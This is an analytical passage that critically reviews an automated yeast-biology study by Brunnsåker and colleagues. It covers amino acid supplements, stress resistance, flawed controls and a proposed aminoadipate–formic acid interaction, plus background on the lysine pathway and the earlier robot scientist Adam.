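Brunnsåker and colleagues cite a 2003 gene activity study by Erasmus, van der Merwe and van Vuuren as evidence that lysine-related genes become less active under high sugar stress. Cells that make less lysine might benefit from an outside supply. But they might make less because they are growing slowly and need less, in which case extra lysine should not matter. The researchers acknowledge that direct evidence for a functional link is sparse.

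The original correlation could still be real. People who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't, although painkillers relieve headaches. Similarly, a deletion strain with a damaged cell wall might accumulate lysine as protection and still cope badly with sugar. Strains with more lysine would then tend to be less resistant, even though lysine makes each strain more resistant. A common cause could also produce the same pattern.

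### Glutamate relieved formic acid stress, but the control did more

The regression had linked high glutamate with poor resistance to formic acid. In this experiment the yeast received 10 mM formic acid with 0, 1 or 10 mM glutamate, and glutamate improved growth by 9.5% per mM (p < 0.001), which compounds to about 2.5 times the growth at 10 mM. Alanine at 10 mM multiplied growth by 5.9 (p < 0.001) and almost cancelled the effect of the acid.

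Because the control amino acid had such a large effect, the experiment cannot show that glutamate has any special role. A shared effect of both amino acids, such as supplying nitrogen or making the medium less acidic, could account for all of glutamate's benefit. The result is even compatible with the original prediction. If a typical amino acid multiplies growth by 5.9 and glutamate multiplies it by only 2.5, glutamate may have a harmful effect of its own that cancels part of the general benefit. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would need to know how a typical amino acid affects yeast in formic acid, which they can't learn from a single control.

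The article's results table gives the opposite signs for this experiment, with a prediction of more resistance and an observation of less. The text is more likely to be right, because the hypothesis in the same row predicts less resistance. Someone probably swapped the two signs in the table, but the observation contradicts the prediction in both versions.

A more serious problem is the doubt about whether the control was alanine, as in the article, or arginine, as in most of the figure in Brunnsåker's thesis. The difference matters because arginine can be alkaline. Formic acid enters cells mainly in its uncharged form, and the share of the acid in this form is

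1 / (1 + 10^(pH − 3.75))

Formic acid is 85% undissociated at pH 3 but only 5% at pH 5. If the laboratory used pure arginine rather than its hydrochloride salt, 10 mM would neutralise almost all of the 10 mM formic acid. The yeast would then grow almost normally without having gained any resistance. Alanine takes up very few protons at this acidity, so it would have to cancel the acid's effect in some other way.

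Acidity might explain glutamate's benefit too. Laboratories often use glutamate as its sodium salt, which takes up some protons in an acidic medium, though fewer than pure arginine. The main text doesn't give the chemical form of the stock solutions or the pH of the cultures. Measuring the pH of each mixture before adding yeast would be an easy way to check this explanation. The journal article is later than the thesis and may simply correct it, but the doubt about the control makes the +486% hard to interpret.

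Brunnsåker and colleagues note that a 2022 study by Zeng and colleagues had already reported that glutamate affects tolerance of formic acid.

### Glutamine and leucine made acetic acid equally harmful

The regression had linked low glutamine with poor resistance to acetic acid, so the researchers predicted that extra glutamine would help. Instead, it reduced growth by 4.3% per mM (p < 0.05), which compounds to about 36% at 10 mM. Leucine reduced growth by 36.9% at the same dose (p < 0.01).

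These effects are almost identical, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute the harm to glutamine in particular. One possible shared cause is proton uptake. Protons enter yeast cells along with amino acids, and acetic acid releases more protons inside the cell, so any amino acid might add to the protons the cell has to pump out. But if this were the cause, the amino acids should also have done harm in the formic acid experiment, where both helped. Alternatively, glutamine and leucine may both have delayed growth slightly, which can look like an interaction in the AUC.

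The article is inconsistent about whether glutamine accumulated. The results table shows a rise, but the text reports no significant accumulation, and the discussion repeats that the supplement did not have its intended effect in this experiment. The two passages agree, so the table is probably wrong. If so, the experiment did not test whether more glutamine inside the cell improves resistance. If the table is right, the experiment did test this, and the prediction failed.

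### Arginine did little against lithium, and proline did little against lactic acid

The lithium hypothesis came from the rule that deletion strains with poor lithium resistance tend to contain less arginine. Extra arginine accumulated in unstressed cells at the higher dose (p < 0.05), but it had little effect on yeast growth in 100 mM lithium chloride.

Adding alanine made growth in lithium 15.9% lower than the separate effects of alanine and lithium would predict (p < 0.05). Lithium alone left about 15% of normal growth, so this interaction lowers the expected figure by only two or three percentage points. But alanine also reduced the amount of arginine in unstressed cells. The original rule associates low arginine with poor lithium resistance, and the alanine cultures showed both. Alanine, the control, may therefore have come closer to testing the original hypothesis than the arginine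 supplement did.

The two results would be consistent if normal yeast already has all the arginine it needs to cope with lithium. Extra arginine would then make no difference, but having less would do harm. The regression's linear model cannot represent such a relationship.

This reading is tentative because alanine may make yeast more sensitive to several stressors. Alanine also made caffeine more harmful, although the regression had linked low arginine with better caffeine resistance. A more direct test would lower arginine without adding another amino acid, for example by reducing the activity of a gene that yeast needs to make arginine.

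In the last of the five experiments, proline was predicted to help yeast resist lactic acid. It accumulated in the cells but had very little effect on resistance. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that proline and alanine both affected growth moderately, but only alanine's effect was significant (−38.6% at 20 mM, p < 0.001). They do not specify whether this is alanine's interaction with lactic acid or its effect on growth in general, so it is uncertain whether alanine changed resistance.

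For both pairs, "little effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect". With about ten cultures per group on a single plate, a modest benefit could go unnoticed. The main text does not give the confidence interval, which would show how large a benefit the data can exclude.

### The negative controls were not neutral

The system chose each control because its regression coefficient for the trait was zero, so it should have had no particular effect on resistance. Across the seven experiments on the original hypotheses, at least six of the controls interacted significantly with the stressor, and the seventh may have too. Only five of the seven supplements did. If the controls had been neutral, fewer than one should have reached significance by chance. A zero coefficient was therefore poor evidence that a large dose of an amino acid would not affect normal yeast.

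Alanine, the most common control, had no consistent effect. It made caffeine and lithium more harmful but relieved stress from spermine and, if the article names the right control, formic acid. The researchers therefore could not measure its effect once and subtract it from every result.

Amino acids can also look harmless until a cell is under stress. *Tolerance of pentose utilising yeast to hydrogen peroxide-induced oxidative stress* describes tests on another species, *Pichia guilliermondii*, in which single amino acids had little effect on the metabolic activity of unstressed cells. But under 2.5 mM hydrogen peroxide, lysine, leucine, tryptophan and histidine helped slightly, while methionine did harm. Testing each control only on unstressed yeast would therefore not have been enough to show that it was harmless.

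This also affects how to interpret the successful predictions. When the researchers call an effect specific, they have compared the supplement with one other active substance, not with a neutral baseline. Testing all twenty amino acids against all seven stressors could supply that baseline and show which effects differ from those of amino acids in general. With ten cultures per group, including groups with no stressor or no supplement, the experiment would take 1,680 cultures, about 2.6 times as many as the study grew.

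### Which part of each hypothesis failed?

For a prediction to hold, the supplement had to raise the amino acid's level in the cells, and the higher level then had to change resistance as predicted. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that the supplement did not raise the level in the tests of glutamate with spermine, glutamate with formic acid, and glutamine with acetic acid. If so, the last two experiments are weak evidence against the original links. The results for lysine, arginine and proline are stronger evidence against the regression, because all three accumulated and resistance still did not change as predicted. Some doubt remains because the researchers checked accumulation only in unstressed cells and only after 20 hours.

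Overall, the results give little sign that the regression can predict the direction of an effect. Of the five original hypotheses with a significant interaction, two went in the predicted direction and three went in the opposite direction. Random guessing would get two or fewer right half the time. But five results are too few to dismiss the method, because even a method that is right 70% of the time would get two or fewer out of five about 16% of the time.

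The researchers reversed some hypotheses, but this does not explain the failures either. Of the three they reversed, one held, one showed the opposite of the predicted effect and one showed little effect. Of the four they tested as generated, one held, two showed the opposite effect and one showed little effect.

Brunnsåker describes a more encouraging example from a related study. The group used a model trained on strains without certain pairs of genes to form a hypothesis linking inositol, a small molecule that yeast uses in its membranes, to tolerance of table salt. In an automated experiment, inositol relieved salt stress, and higher doses helped more. Data from strains with deleted genes can therefore lead to a feeding experiment that works, although one selected example does not show how often this happens.

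### Measuring flows as well as levels

To find out when a supplement acts through other compounds, Brunnsåker and colleagues propose fluxomics, the large-scale measurement of how fast compounds move through a cell's reactions, together with dynamic models, which describe how levels change over time. A minimal model of one amino acid shows why this could help. Let A be its level in the cell, u the rate of uptake, s the rate at which the cell makes it, and k the fraction used up per minute. Then

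dA/dt = u + s − kA

and the level settles where inflow equals use, at A = (u + s)/k. Suppose the total inflow is 10 units per minute and k is 0.1, so the level is 100. A supplement then doubles the inflow to 20. If the cell responds by using the amino acid twice as fast, k rises to 0.2 and the level stays at 100. A measurement of the level would suggest that the supplement did nothing, although twice as much material now flows into other compounds. Something like this may have happened with glutamate.

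Researchers can measure such flows by feeding cells a supplement that contains a heavy form of carbon or nitrogen, then using a mass spectrometer to follow the heavy atoms into other compounds. They would need to take samples at several times during growth. Each experiment would take more work, but the results could show which product of glutamate to test next.

The researchers also suggest a non-linear model, which could allow for a threshold, as when yeast already has enough arginine to cope with lithium. Fitting such a model would take more than the two doses of supplement per experiment that the group used for caffeine, spermine and formic acid.

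Even with flow measurements, metabolites would give an incomplete picture. In the thesis, Brunnsåker points out that mass spectrometry misses a large share of them, so a pathway can look inactive because the instrument does not detect its compounds. He recommends also measuring gene activity and proteins, since a cell may respond to a supplement through a signal that barely changes its metabolites.

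## How did the system find that aminoadipate relieves formic acid stress?

The aminoadipate hypothesis came from a failed prediction. Extra glutamate improved the growth of yeast exposed to formic acid, although it was predicted to reduce it, and the negative control improved growth even more. The researchers then searched mass spectrometry measurements of many other metabolites in the same cultures for a compound that might explain why some cultures tolerated the acid better than others.

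### How a regression picked aminoadipate

For each culture with formic acid, the researchers had an AUC and a metabolite profile, the list of levels of all the compounds that the instrument had reliably detected. Software fitted an elastic net regression, the method behind the original hypotheses. This time it predicted a culture's growth from its chemistry:

AUC = β₀ + β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + …

Each m is the level of one metabolite. A positive coefficient means that cultures with more of the metabolite tended to grow more. The software repeated the fit on different subsets of the cultures, averaged the coefficients and ranked the metabolites by the size of their average coefficient. The ranking makes sense only if all the levels are first put on a common scale. Otherwise an abundant compound gets a small coefficient because its numbers are large.

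Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock, so any compound above it in the ranking went untested. The researchers combined it with the stressor and dose from the experiment's records to make a logic program. It would have the same parts as the lithium rule, with "+ Aminoadipate" in place of "− Arginine" and conditions that specify increased resistance to 10 mM formic acid.

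In this form, the hypothesis could serve as input to the first step of the workflow. The LLM agents then planned an experiment, and the robots ran it on a new plate.

In one respect, this hypothesis had a better foundation than the original 1,933. It came from the reference strain, in the laboratory's own medium and at the same dose of acid as in the new test, so the researchers did not have to assume that a pattern in deletion strains would hold in normal yeast. They also did not have to reverse the hypothesis, because it already predicted what would happen if the level of the compound rose.

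### Which experiment supplied the data?

The article gives two different sources for the data behind this finding. In the text, Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the data came from hypothesis 3, which concerns glutamate and formic acid. But a note to the table of hypotheses and the caption of the aminoadipate results both name hypothesis 4, which concerns glutamine and acetic acid.

The text is right, because the same caption describes a model that predicts resistance to formic acid, and the cultures in the hypothesis 4 experiment received acetic acid. Both the text and the caption also cite the graph for glutamate and spermine, but the formic acid results are in the graph below it. These errors are probably left over from a draft with different numbering.

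### Forty cultures but only four treatments

The glutamate experiment had four groups with formic acid: one without a supplement, one with 1 mM glutamate, one with 10 mM glutamate and one with 10 mM of the control amino acid. Each group had ten cultures, so the regression had at most forty data points. It probably had fewer, because the software removed outliers from both the growth data and the chemical profiles. The software also kept compounds with up to a third of their measurements missing and filled the gaps with values predicted from the rest of the data.

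Forty cultures are also less informative than they seem, because the ten in each group had the same treatment. Suppose the average AUCs of the four groups are 1, 1, 2 and 6, and a metabolite has a level of 10 in the first three groups and 20 in the last. Across the groups, the metabolite's correlation with growth is 0.98, although its level differs only between the group that grew well and the other three. Any compound that the control amino acid happened to raise would look like an excellent predictor of resistance.

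Cross-validation gives little protection against this if it leaves out individual cultures, as is usual, because the model then trains on other cultures with the same treatment as those it must predict. Leaving out a whole group at a time would be a stricter check, but four groups are very few for that.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The instrument measured the metabolites after 20 hours, when the cultures had already grown well or badly. A culture that has used up most of its glucose differs chemically from one that has barely started to divide, so a high level of aminoadipate could be a result of good growth.

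If the control was arginine, as most labels in Brunnsåker's thesis indicate, it may have neutralised the acid. The best-growing cultures would then have been under little acid stress, and the regression would mainly have found compounds that differ between stressed and unstressed cells.

For these reasons, the ranking could only identify aminoadipate as a candidate. To show that it protects yeast, the researchers had to add it in an experiment.

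### The result

In the new experiment, growth with aminoadipate and 10 mM formic acid exceeded what their separate effects would predict by 7% per mM (p < 0.05). The researchers counted the effect as specific because proline, the negative control, had no similar effect.

The system had predicted only this one of the study's three positive interactions. The prediction makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. A threshold of 0.05 normally allows for errors in both directions, so if there were no real interaction, a significant result in the predicted direction would occur about 2.5% of the time.

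Aminoadipate's effect is smaller than the effects that led the system to test it. Glutamate's interaction with formic acid was 9.5% per mM, and the control's +486% at 10 mM is about 19% per mM if it compounds evenly. The comparison is rough because the experiments ran on different plates, but it gives no sign that aminoadipate accounts for the benefit of either compound. The follow-up tested aminoadipate by itself and did not test whether glutamate acts through it.

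### What does "partial rescue" mean here?

Brunnsåker and colleagues describe formic acid and aminoadipate as "independently highly toxic to the cells", so the interaction alone does not show that yeast in formic acid grew better with aminoadipate than without it. Most readers will infer that it did, though not as well as yeast without acid, because the researchers call the result a "partial rescue of formic acid stress".

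Suppose formic acid alone leaves yeast with 20% of its normal growth, and 10 mM aminoadipate alone leaves it with 40%. If the two effects simply multiplied, yeast exposed to both would have 8% of its normal growth. An interaction of +7% per mM roughly doubles this to 16%, which is still below the 20% with formic acid alone.

In one sense, the yeast in this example has still become more resistant. Formic acid cuts growth by 80% in the ordinary medium (from 100 to 20), but by only 60% in the medium with aminoadipate (from 40 to 16). By the same figures, though, aminoadipate cuts growth by 60% in the ordinary medium and by only 20% in the acid, so formic acid could also be said to protect yeast from aminoadipate. The regression has a single coefficient for the interaction, so it cannot show which substance relieves the harm of the other.

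If aminoadipate were less toxic, the same interaction would make yeast grow better with both substances than with formic acid alone. For example, if aminoadipate alone allowed 80% of normal growth and the acid alone allowed 20%, the expected growth with both would be 16%. The interaction would raise this to 31%.

Aminoadipate helps stressed yeast if its interaction with formic acid outweighs the harm it does alone. This requires aminoadipate alone to reduce growth by less than about 6.5% per mM (1 − 1/1.07), so the total reduction that the interaction can offset depends on the dose. The article's text does not give the aminoadipate doses, but the controls in the other experiments had 5, 10 or 20 mM, to match the supplement. The table shows what each dose would imply. Its last column assumes that aminoadipate alone is as harmful as caffeine was in the arginine experiment, where caffeine left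 47% of normal growth.

| Dose of aminoadipate | Interaction multiplies growth by | Stressed yeast benefits if aminoadipate alone leaves more than | Change in stressed yeast's growth if it leaves 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mM | 1.40 | 71% of normal growth | −35% |
| 10 mM | 1.97 | 51% | −8% |
| 20 mM | 3.87 | 26% | +80% |

At 5 or 10 mM, a highly toxic compound would probably leave stressed yeast no better off or worse off, but at 20 mM it could help. The researchers list all the coefficients in a supplementary table, including those for aminoadipate's separate effect and its interaction with the acid. If those two add up to less than zero on the logarithmic scale, aminoadipate did not improve growth in formic acid.

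In the discussion, the researchers write that aminoadipate "confers resistance to formic acid stress", whereas Brunnsåker's thesis mentions only an "association" between the two. "Association" is too weak, because the researchers added the compound and observed the result. "Confers resistance" is accurate only in the relative sense, unless the separate effects show that stressed cultures grew more with aminoadipate. "Positive interaction" would describe the result whether or not they did.

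### How saturation could produce the same number

Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that saturation may affect the growth data, because each substance is so toxic by itself that further harm may barely show.

One cause is that the cells the robot puts into each well at the start scatter light even if they never divide. Subtracting the background does not remove this signal, because the background comes from wells without yeast.

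Such a floor under the AUC, even a small one, is enough to produce the whole reported effect. Suppose normal growth is 100 units, formic acid alone leaves 10, aminoadipate alone leaves 20 and both together leave 2, so there is no interaction at all. Now add 5 units to each figure for the starting cells. The measured values are 105, 15, 25 and 7. From the first three, the regression would expect

15 × 25 / 105 ≈ 3.6

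for the cultures with both substances. The measured value is 7, which is 1.96 times as high. At a dose of 10 mM, that is almost exactly +7% per mM.

The other cause is biological. If the acid has already stopped most of the cells from dividing, aminoadipate can't slow those cells any further, so it seems less harmful. The interaction's effect on growth would then be real, but it would not mean that aminoadipate had protected the cells.

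Proline is a weak safeguard against either error. A harmless control does not push growth towards the floor, so it would show no interaction even if the floor distorted the aminoadipate result. In the example, a control with no effect by itself would leave the measured values at 105 and 15, and the regression would correctly show no interaction. The difference between aminoadipate and proline might therefore reflect only that aminoadipate is toxic and proline is not. A better control would be an unrelated compound that slows yeast about as much as aminoadipate does. Lower doses of both substances would also help, because the cultures would grow well above the floor.

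### Did aminoadipate rise inside the cells?

The hypothesis was that more aminoadipate inside the cell makes yeast more resistant, so the supplement first had to raise the level there. The prediction was an increase, but the article's results table shows a minus sign, which its key defines as a decrease. The key has a separate symbol for inconclusive changes, and none of the other eight entries shows a decrease. Taken literally, the result means that feeding yeast aminoadipate lowered the amount in its cells.

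Brunnsåker and colleagues do not discuss this in the text. Their list of experiments in which the supplement failed to accumulate includes hypotheses 2, 3 and 4 but not the aminoadipate hypothesis, so the minus could be a misprint. The same table appears to have the wrong signs for glutamate with formic acid, and it conflicts with the text on whether glutamine accumulated.

If the decrease is real, the cells may have made less of the compound themselves or used it up faster. But a toxic supplement leaves few cells to extract, which makes the measurement less reliable.

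The instrument may also have partly measured O-acetylhomoserine, a compound yeast makes on the way to the amino acid methionine. It has the same chemical formula as aminoadipate, C₆H₁₁NO₄, and therefore the same mass, so the spectrometer can separate the two only by how fast they travel through the gas. If their signals overlapped, a fall in O-acetylhomoserine could look like a fall in aminoadipate. This could explain the result only if the cells had taken up little of the supplement, since a large uptake would outweigh the fall in O-acetylhomoserine. Measuring pure samples of both compounds would show whether the instrument can separate them.

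As in the other experiments, the test for accumulation covered only cultures without the stressor. This limitation is especially important here because the link found by regression came from cells exposed to formic acid. Aminoadipate may have risen in those cells even if it fell in unstressed ones. The public data should allow a comparison of cultures given formic acid alone with those given both formic acid and aminoadipate.

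Until someone makes that comparison, the experiment shows only that cultures given both aminoadipate and formic acid grew differently than the separate effects of the two would predict. It does not show that a higher level of aminoadipate inside the cells was responsible, and a real decrease in that level would count against that explanation. The researchers nevertheless write that the result confirmed the hypothesis. They called the glutamate and spermine hypotheses only partially consistent with the data, although resistance also changed as predicted in those cases and the supplement also failed to accumulate. By the same standard, the aminoadipate hypothesis is partially consistent at best.

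### How stored data answered the proline hypothesis

The aminoadipate plate also provided data on a ninth hypothesis, that extra proline makes formic acid more harmful. The original regression had linked high proline with poor resistance to the acid. Proline had been the negative control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the laboratory had already grown yeast with proline, with formic acid, with both and with neither.

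Before planning a new experiment, the system checks whether the graph database has any data on the combination of compound and stressor. This first query returns only true or false. If it returns true, a second query retrieves the data; otherwise, the hypothesis goes on to the LLM agents and the robots as usual. The search works because the database records each culture's supplement and stressor separately from the experiment's purpose. A file labelled only "negative control for hypothesis 8" would have been much harder to find.

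The stored data showed no decrease in resistance with proline. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that this result is inconsistent with the hypothesis, so testing it in a new experiment can be a lower priority. This saved the laboratory a plate of eighty cultures and, based on the study's average, about 122 mass spectrometry measurements.

Lowering the hypothesis's priority rather than rejecting it was justified. The results table marks the change in proline inside the cells as inconclusive, so the cells may never have contained the extra proline that the hypothesis requires. Proline did accumulate in the lactic acid experiment, possibly because the dose was higher. The control also tested only one dose, so the data can't show whether more proline would have had an effect. Gower describes the stored data as enough to "partially answer" the question.

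Proline had no clear effect in these cultures, which suggests that aminoadipate's interaction with formic acid is specific and also counts against the proline hypothesis. If proline had a real effect that the plate didn't detect, both conclusions would need revision. If proline had made the acid more harmful, as the regression suggested, it would also have been a misleading control, because aminoadipate would have looked better by comparison.

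This kind of reuse may be less common than the example suggests. The system normally chooses a control amino acid whose coefficient is zero for the logic program under test, so no hypothesis in the pool links that amino acid to that program. Stored control data can then help only with hypotheses from other programs about the same stressor. The proline hypothesis came from another program because it concerned decreased resistance to formic acid, whereas the aminoadipate experiment tested increased resistance.

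## What could explain the effect of aminoadipate?

Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest possible mechanisms for arginine with caffeine and for glutamate with spermine, but none for aminoadipate with formic acid. Decades of research on both substances suggest several explanations, none of which the Chalmers experiments tested.

### From 2-oxoglutarate to lysine

Aminoadipate resembles glutamate but has six carbon atoms instead of five. Yeast makes it about halfway along the pathway that turns 2-oxoglutarate, a compound in the cell's central energy metabolism, into lysine. The table shows the main steps and the enzymes that *Comparative Analyses of Homocitrate Synthase Genes of Ascomycetous Yeasts* lists for each.

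| Step | Main enzyme |
|---|---|
| 2-oxoglutarate + acetyl-CoA → homocitrate | Lys20 or Lys21 |
| Homocitrate → homoisocitrate | Lys4 |
| Homoisocitrate → ketoadipate | Lys12 |
| Ketoadipate + glutamate → aminoadipate + 2-oxoglutarate | Aminoadipate aminotransferase |
| Aminoadipate → aminoadipate semialdehyde | Lys2, which Lys5 activates |
| Aminoadipate semialdehyde + glutamate → saccharopine | Lys9 |
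| Saccharopine → lysine + 2-oxoglutarate | Lys1 |

The early steps lengthen the carbon chain. Acetyl-CoA adds two carbons to the five of 2-oxoglutarate, and one carbon later leaves as carbon dioxide. In fungi these steps take place in the mitochondria, the compartments where cells respire, according to *The AMP-Activated Protein Kinase (AMPK) Positively Regulates Lysine Biosynthesis*, a study of an edible mushroom with the same pathway.

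Both of lysine's nitrogen atoms come from glutamate. One glutamate molecule donates its amino group to ketoadipate, which becomes aminoadipate. Lys9 then attaches a second glutamate to the chain, and Lys1 cuts the product so that the nitrogen stays on the lysine and the rest of the glutamate leaves as 2-oxoglutarate.

### Why is extra aminoadipate toxic?

Yeast makes aminoadipate all the time, but a large dose slows its growth in minimal medium. The cells swell, grow several buds at once or form long filaments, so they probably have trouble dividing. These cells scatter light differently from normal ones, which makes optical density a less reliable measure of their number.

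When a cell receives a lot of aminoadipate, a toxic intermediate builds up further along the lysine pathway. This is most likely aminoadipate semialdehyde, the product of Lys2, because aldehydes react readily with proteins. Mutants without a working LYS2 or LYS5 gene cannot make the semialdehyde, and they tolerate aminoadipate well. They can even use aminoadipate as their main source of nitrogen, which normal yeast cannot do.

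Geneticists have used this difference since the 1970s to find such mutants. They spread yeast on a plate with aminoadipate as the nitrogen source, plus lysine, which the mutants cannot make. Normal cells fail to grow, and most of the colonies that appear have a defect in LYS2 or, less often, LYS5. Some survivors have a weakened Lys2 enzyme and still make enough lysine to live, but too little of the intermediate to poison them.

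The Chalmers strain makes its own lysine, so its Lys2 works and the strain should be sensitive to aminoadipate. In earlier experiments, adding any one of seven amino acids, including arginine, glutamine, methionine and serine, reversed aminoadipate's inhibition of normal yeast. The Chalmers medium contained none of the seven, which fits the researchers' description of aminoadipate as highly toxic by itself.

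### Adam and the enzyme that makes aminoadipate

For a long time nobody was sure which genes encode the aminotransferase that turns ketoadipate into aminoadipate. In the 1960s, biochemists found that yeast has at least two versions of the enzyme. Adam, one of King's earlier robot scientists, later provided evidence about the genes. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes how Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 "orphan" enzymes, whose genes were thought to be unknown.

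Adam's database contained only one gene for this enzyme, from the rat. The software searched the yeast genome for similar genes and found three: ARO8, BNA3 and YER152C. If one of them encodes the enzyme, a strain lacking that gene should respond unusually to compounds from nearby steps in the pathway. Adam therefore grew each deletion strain and normal yeast with and without lysine, aminoadipate or saccharopine. Each plate held 24 cultures of every combination of strain and medium, according to the study's *Supporting Online Material*. The Chalmers experiments used the same logic, but with a stressor instead of a missing gene.

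All three deletion strains responded differently from normal yeast. With the most informative supplement, software could distinguish the deletion strain's growth response from the normal one with 80% accuracy for ARO8, 73% for BNA3 and 74% for YER152C. The probability of doing so well by chance was below 0.01% for ARO8, 0.8% for BNA3 and 3.3% for YER152C.

Growth is indirect evidence, so people then tested the proteins by hand. They purified each one and mixed it with aminoadipate and 2-oxoglutarate. A working aminotransferase moves the amino group from aminoadipate to 2-oxoglutarate, which produces glutamate. A second enzyme in the mixture broke down the glutamate and produced NADPH. NADPH absorbs ultraviolet light, so absorbance rose if the protein was active. King and colleagues report that these tests confirmed all three hypotheses.

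They also made strains that each lacked two of the genes. Yeast lacking both ARO8 and BNA3 could not survive. Removing YER152C as well as ARO8 strengthened the effect of the supplements, but removing it as well as BNA3 made little difference. *Summary of Evidence About the Genes Encoding the Orphan Enzyme 2A2OA*, a document from the same project, rates the evidence for YER152C as the weakest.

ARO8 was not a new discovery, since other researchers had shown in 1998 that its protein has this activity, and one database already listed it. Adam's list of candidates may also be incomplete, because *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases* reports that Aro9, which Adam's search had not proposed, acts on aminoadipate too. King and colleagues were right to be cautious in writing that their result "perhaps solves" a 50-year-old puzzle, since *Interconnected Set of Enzymes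 Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives* still called the fungal enzyme poorly known in 2023.

### How formic acid harms yeast

*Genome-wide search for candidate genes for yeast robustness improvement against formic acid* (Henriques, Mira and Sá-Correia, 2017) describes what probably happens after uncharged formic acid enters a cell. The inside of the cell is nearly neutral, so the acid splits into formate and a proton. The protons acidify the cell and weaken the difference in charge and acidity across its outer membrane, a difference the cell uses to take up nutrients. The cell pumps protons back out, using about one molecule of ATP, its main energy carrier, for each proton.

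Acidity therefore matters as much as dose. In water, 10 mM formic acid has a pH of about 2.9 and is about 88% uncharged, so about 8.8 mM is in the form that enters cells. Henriques and colleagues used 60 to 80 mM in their main screen, but at pH 4.5, so only about 15% (9 to 12 mM) was uncharged. If the Chalmers medium had no added buffer, as the article's description suggests, the treatment was nearly as harsh at a much lower total dose.

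Formate may also block respiration. In mammalian and plant cells it appears to bind cytochrome c oxidase, the enzyme that passes electrons to oxygen. The evidence in yeast is less direct. *Expression of Mitochondrial Cytochrome C Oxidase Chaperone Gene (COX20) Improves Tolerance* links a protein needed to build this enzyme to tolerance of acetic acid, a related weak acid. Yeast with plenty of glucose can get its energy from fermentation, so blocked respiration alone would not explain why it stops growing.

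Yeast defends itself against formic acid with formate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that converts formate into carbon dioxide. In *Formate Dehydrogenase Improves the Resistance to Formic Acid and Acetic Acid Simultaneously*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) more than doubled the enzyme's activity by adding extra copies of its gene. The control strain did not grow with 1 gram of formic acid per litre (22 mM), while the engineered strain began to use glucose after 72 hours and eventually removed about 70% of the acid. The Chalmers cultures contained less than half as much acid but lasted only 20 hours, so there may have been little time for any effect of aminoadipate on this enzyme to appear.

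Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Non-targeted Metabolomic Analysis of Response and Tolerance Mechanism of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, found 226 metabolites whose levels changed under formic acid stress. They infer from the pattern that the acid causes oxidative damage and makes cells use too much ATP. Cells also seem to save energy by making some amino acids and nucleotides more slowly. The main changes they list include glutamate, glutamine and oxidised glutathione, but not aminoadipate or lysine. A metabolite that changes under stress does not necessarily affect tolerance.

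### Why tolerance matters for plant waste

Straw, wood chips and other inedible plant material contain sugars that yeast could ferment into ethanol. The sugars are bound in tough fibres, and the acid or steam treatments that free them also release formic acid, acetic acid and other inhibitors. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae for lignocellulosic ethanol production* reports that these compounds reduce ethanol yield. Formic acid typically reaches about 30 mM in the resulting liquid. Du and colleagues consider formic acid more toxic than acetic acid, though its concentration is usually about a tenth as high.

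Producers can remove the inhibitors, for instance with activated charcoal, but this is expensive and wastes sugar, so many researchers try to make the yeast more tolerant instead. Henriques and colleagues identified 172 genes that help yeast withstand formic acid and 41 whose loss makes it more resistant. One of the 41, TRK1, encodes a potassium transporter. Strains without it accumulated less formic acid, so blocking the acid's entry may be another way to protect cells.

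Aminoadipate is unlikely to be useful as an additive because it poisons normal yeast. It would be more useful as a clue to a gene worth changing, but only if it really protects cells and somebody finds out how.

### An effect through lysine

Added aminoadipate enters the lysine pathway just before the enzyme Lys2, and a cell can turn it into lysine in three steps. This might help if formic acid slows the earlier steps, which aminoadipate would bypass. Lys4, the enzyme for one of those earlier steps, contains a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms that oxidants easily damage. It also works in the mitochondria, where formate may block respiration.

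Something similar happens in fission yeast, a distant relative of brewer's yeast. When researchers blocked its respiration with the drug antimycin A, it grew slowly in minimal medium because it lacked amino acids, according to *Mitochondrial respiration is required to provide amino acids during fermentative proliferation*. Arginine alone restored growth almost as well as a full mixture of amino acids. No other single amino acid did, including lysine, so this result supports a general amino acid shortage more than a shortage of lysine in particular.

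The medium that Henriques and colleagues used already contained 30 milligrams of lysine per litre, yet formic acid still slowed their yeast. A lack of lysine therefore can't be the main cause of the harm.

Aminoadipate also does not give yeast the full saving of NADPH that might explain why lysine protects it against concentrated sugar. Yeast uses four molecules of NADPH to make one lysine from ammonium: two to make the glutamate, one at Lys2 and one at Lys9. Taking up lysine saves all four, while taking up aminoadipate saves only the one used to make the first glutamate.

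Replacing aminoadipate with lysine would be a simple test. If lysine relieves formic acid stress at the same or a lower dose, this explanation becomes much stronger.

### An effect through glutamate

The aminotransferase also works in reverse, as it did in the manual tests of Adam's hypotheses. Added aminoadipate can transfer its amino group to 2-oxoglutarate, producing ketoadipate and glutamate. Ketoadipate accumulates in yeast grown with aminoadipate, which shows that this reaction happens in the cells.

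Glutamate improved growth in formic acid by 9.5% per mM in the earlier Chalmers experiment, compared with 7% for aminoadipate. Each aminoadipate molecule can yield at most one glutamate, so glutamate could account for the whole effect if the cells converted about three-quarters of the aminoadipate. The glutamate might help to make protective glutathione.

But the control amino acid helped far more than glutamate did, so glutamate's benefit was not specific. Yeast also makes glutamate easily from ammonium, and the medium contained plenty of it. A little extra glutamate from aminoadipate may not matter.

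Researchers could trace the supplement by using aminoadipate that contains heavy carbon and heavy nitrogen. Lysine made from it would contain both, whereas the new glutamate would contain only the heavy nitrogen. A mass spectrometer could measure how much of the supplement takes each route, but this wouldn't show which route protects the cell. Removing the aminotransferase would test the glutamate route more directly, but yeast dies without both ARO8 and BNA3.

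### A change in the medium's acidity

Aminoadipate might protect yeast without entering the cells, by raising the pH around them. Whether it raises the pH enough depends on its chemical form, which the article's main text does not specify. In water containing 10 mM formic acid, adding 10 mM aminoadipate as the free acid raises the pH only from about 2.9 to 3.0. The same amount of the monosodium salt raises it to about 4.0, which reduces the uncharged share of the formic acid from 88% to about 37%.

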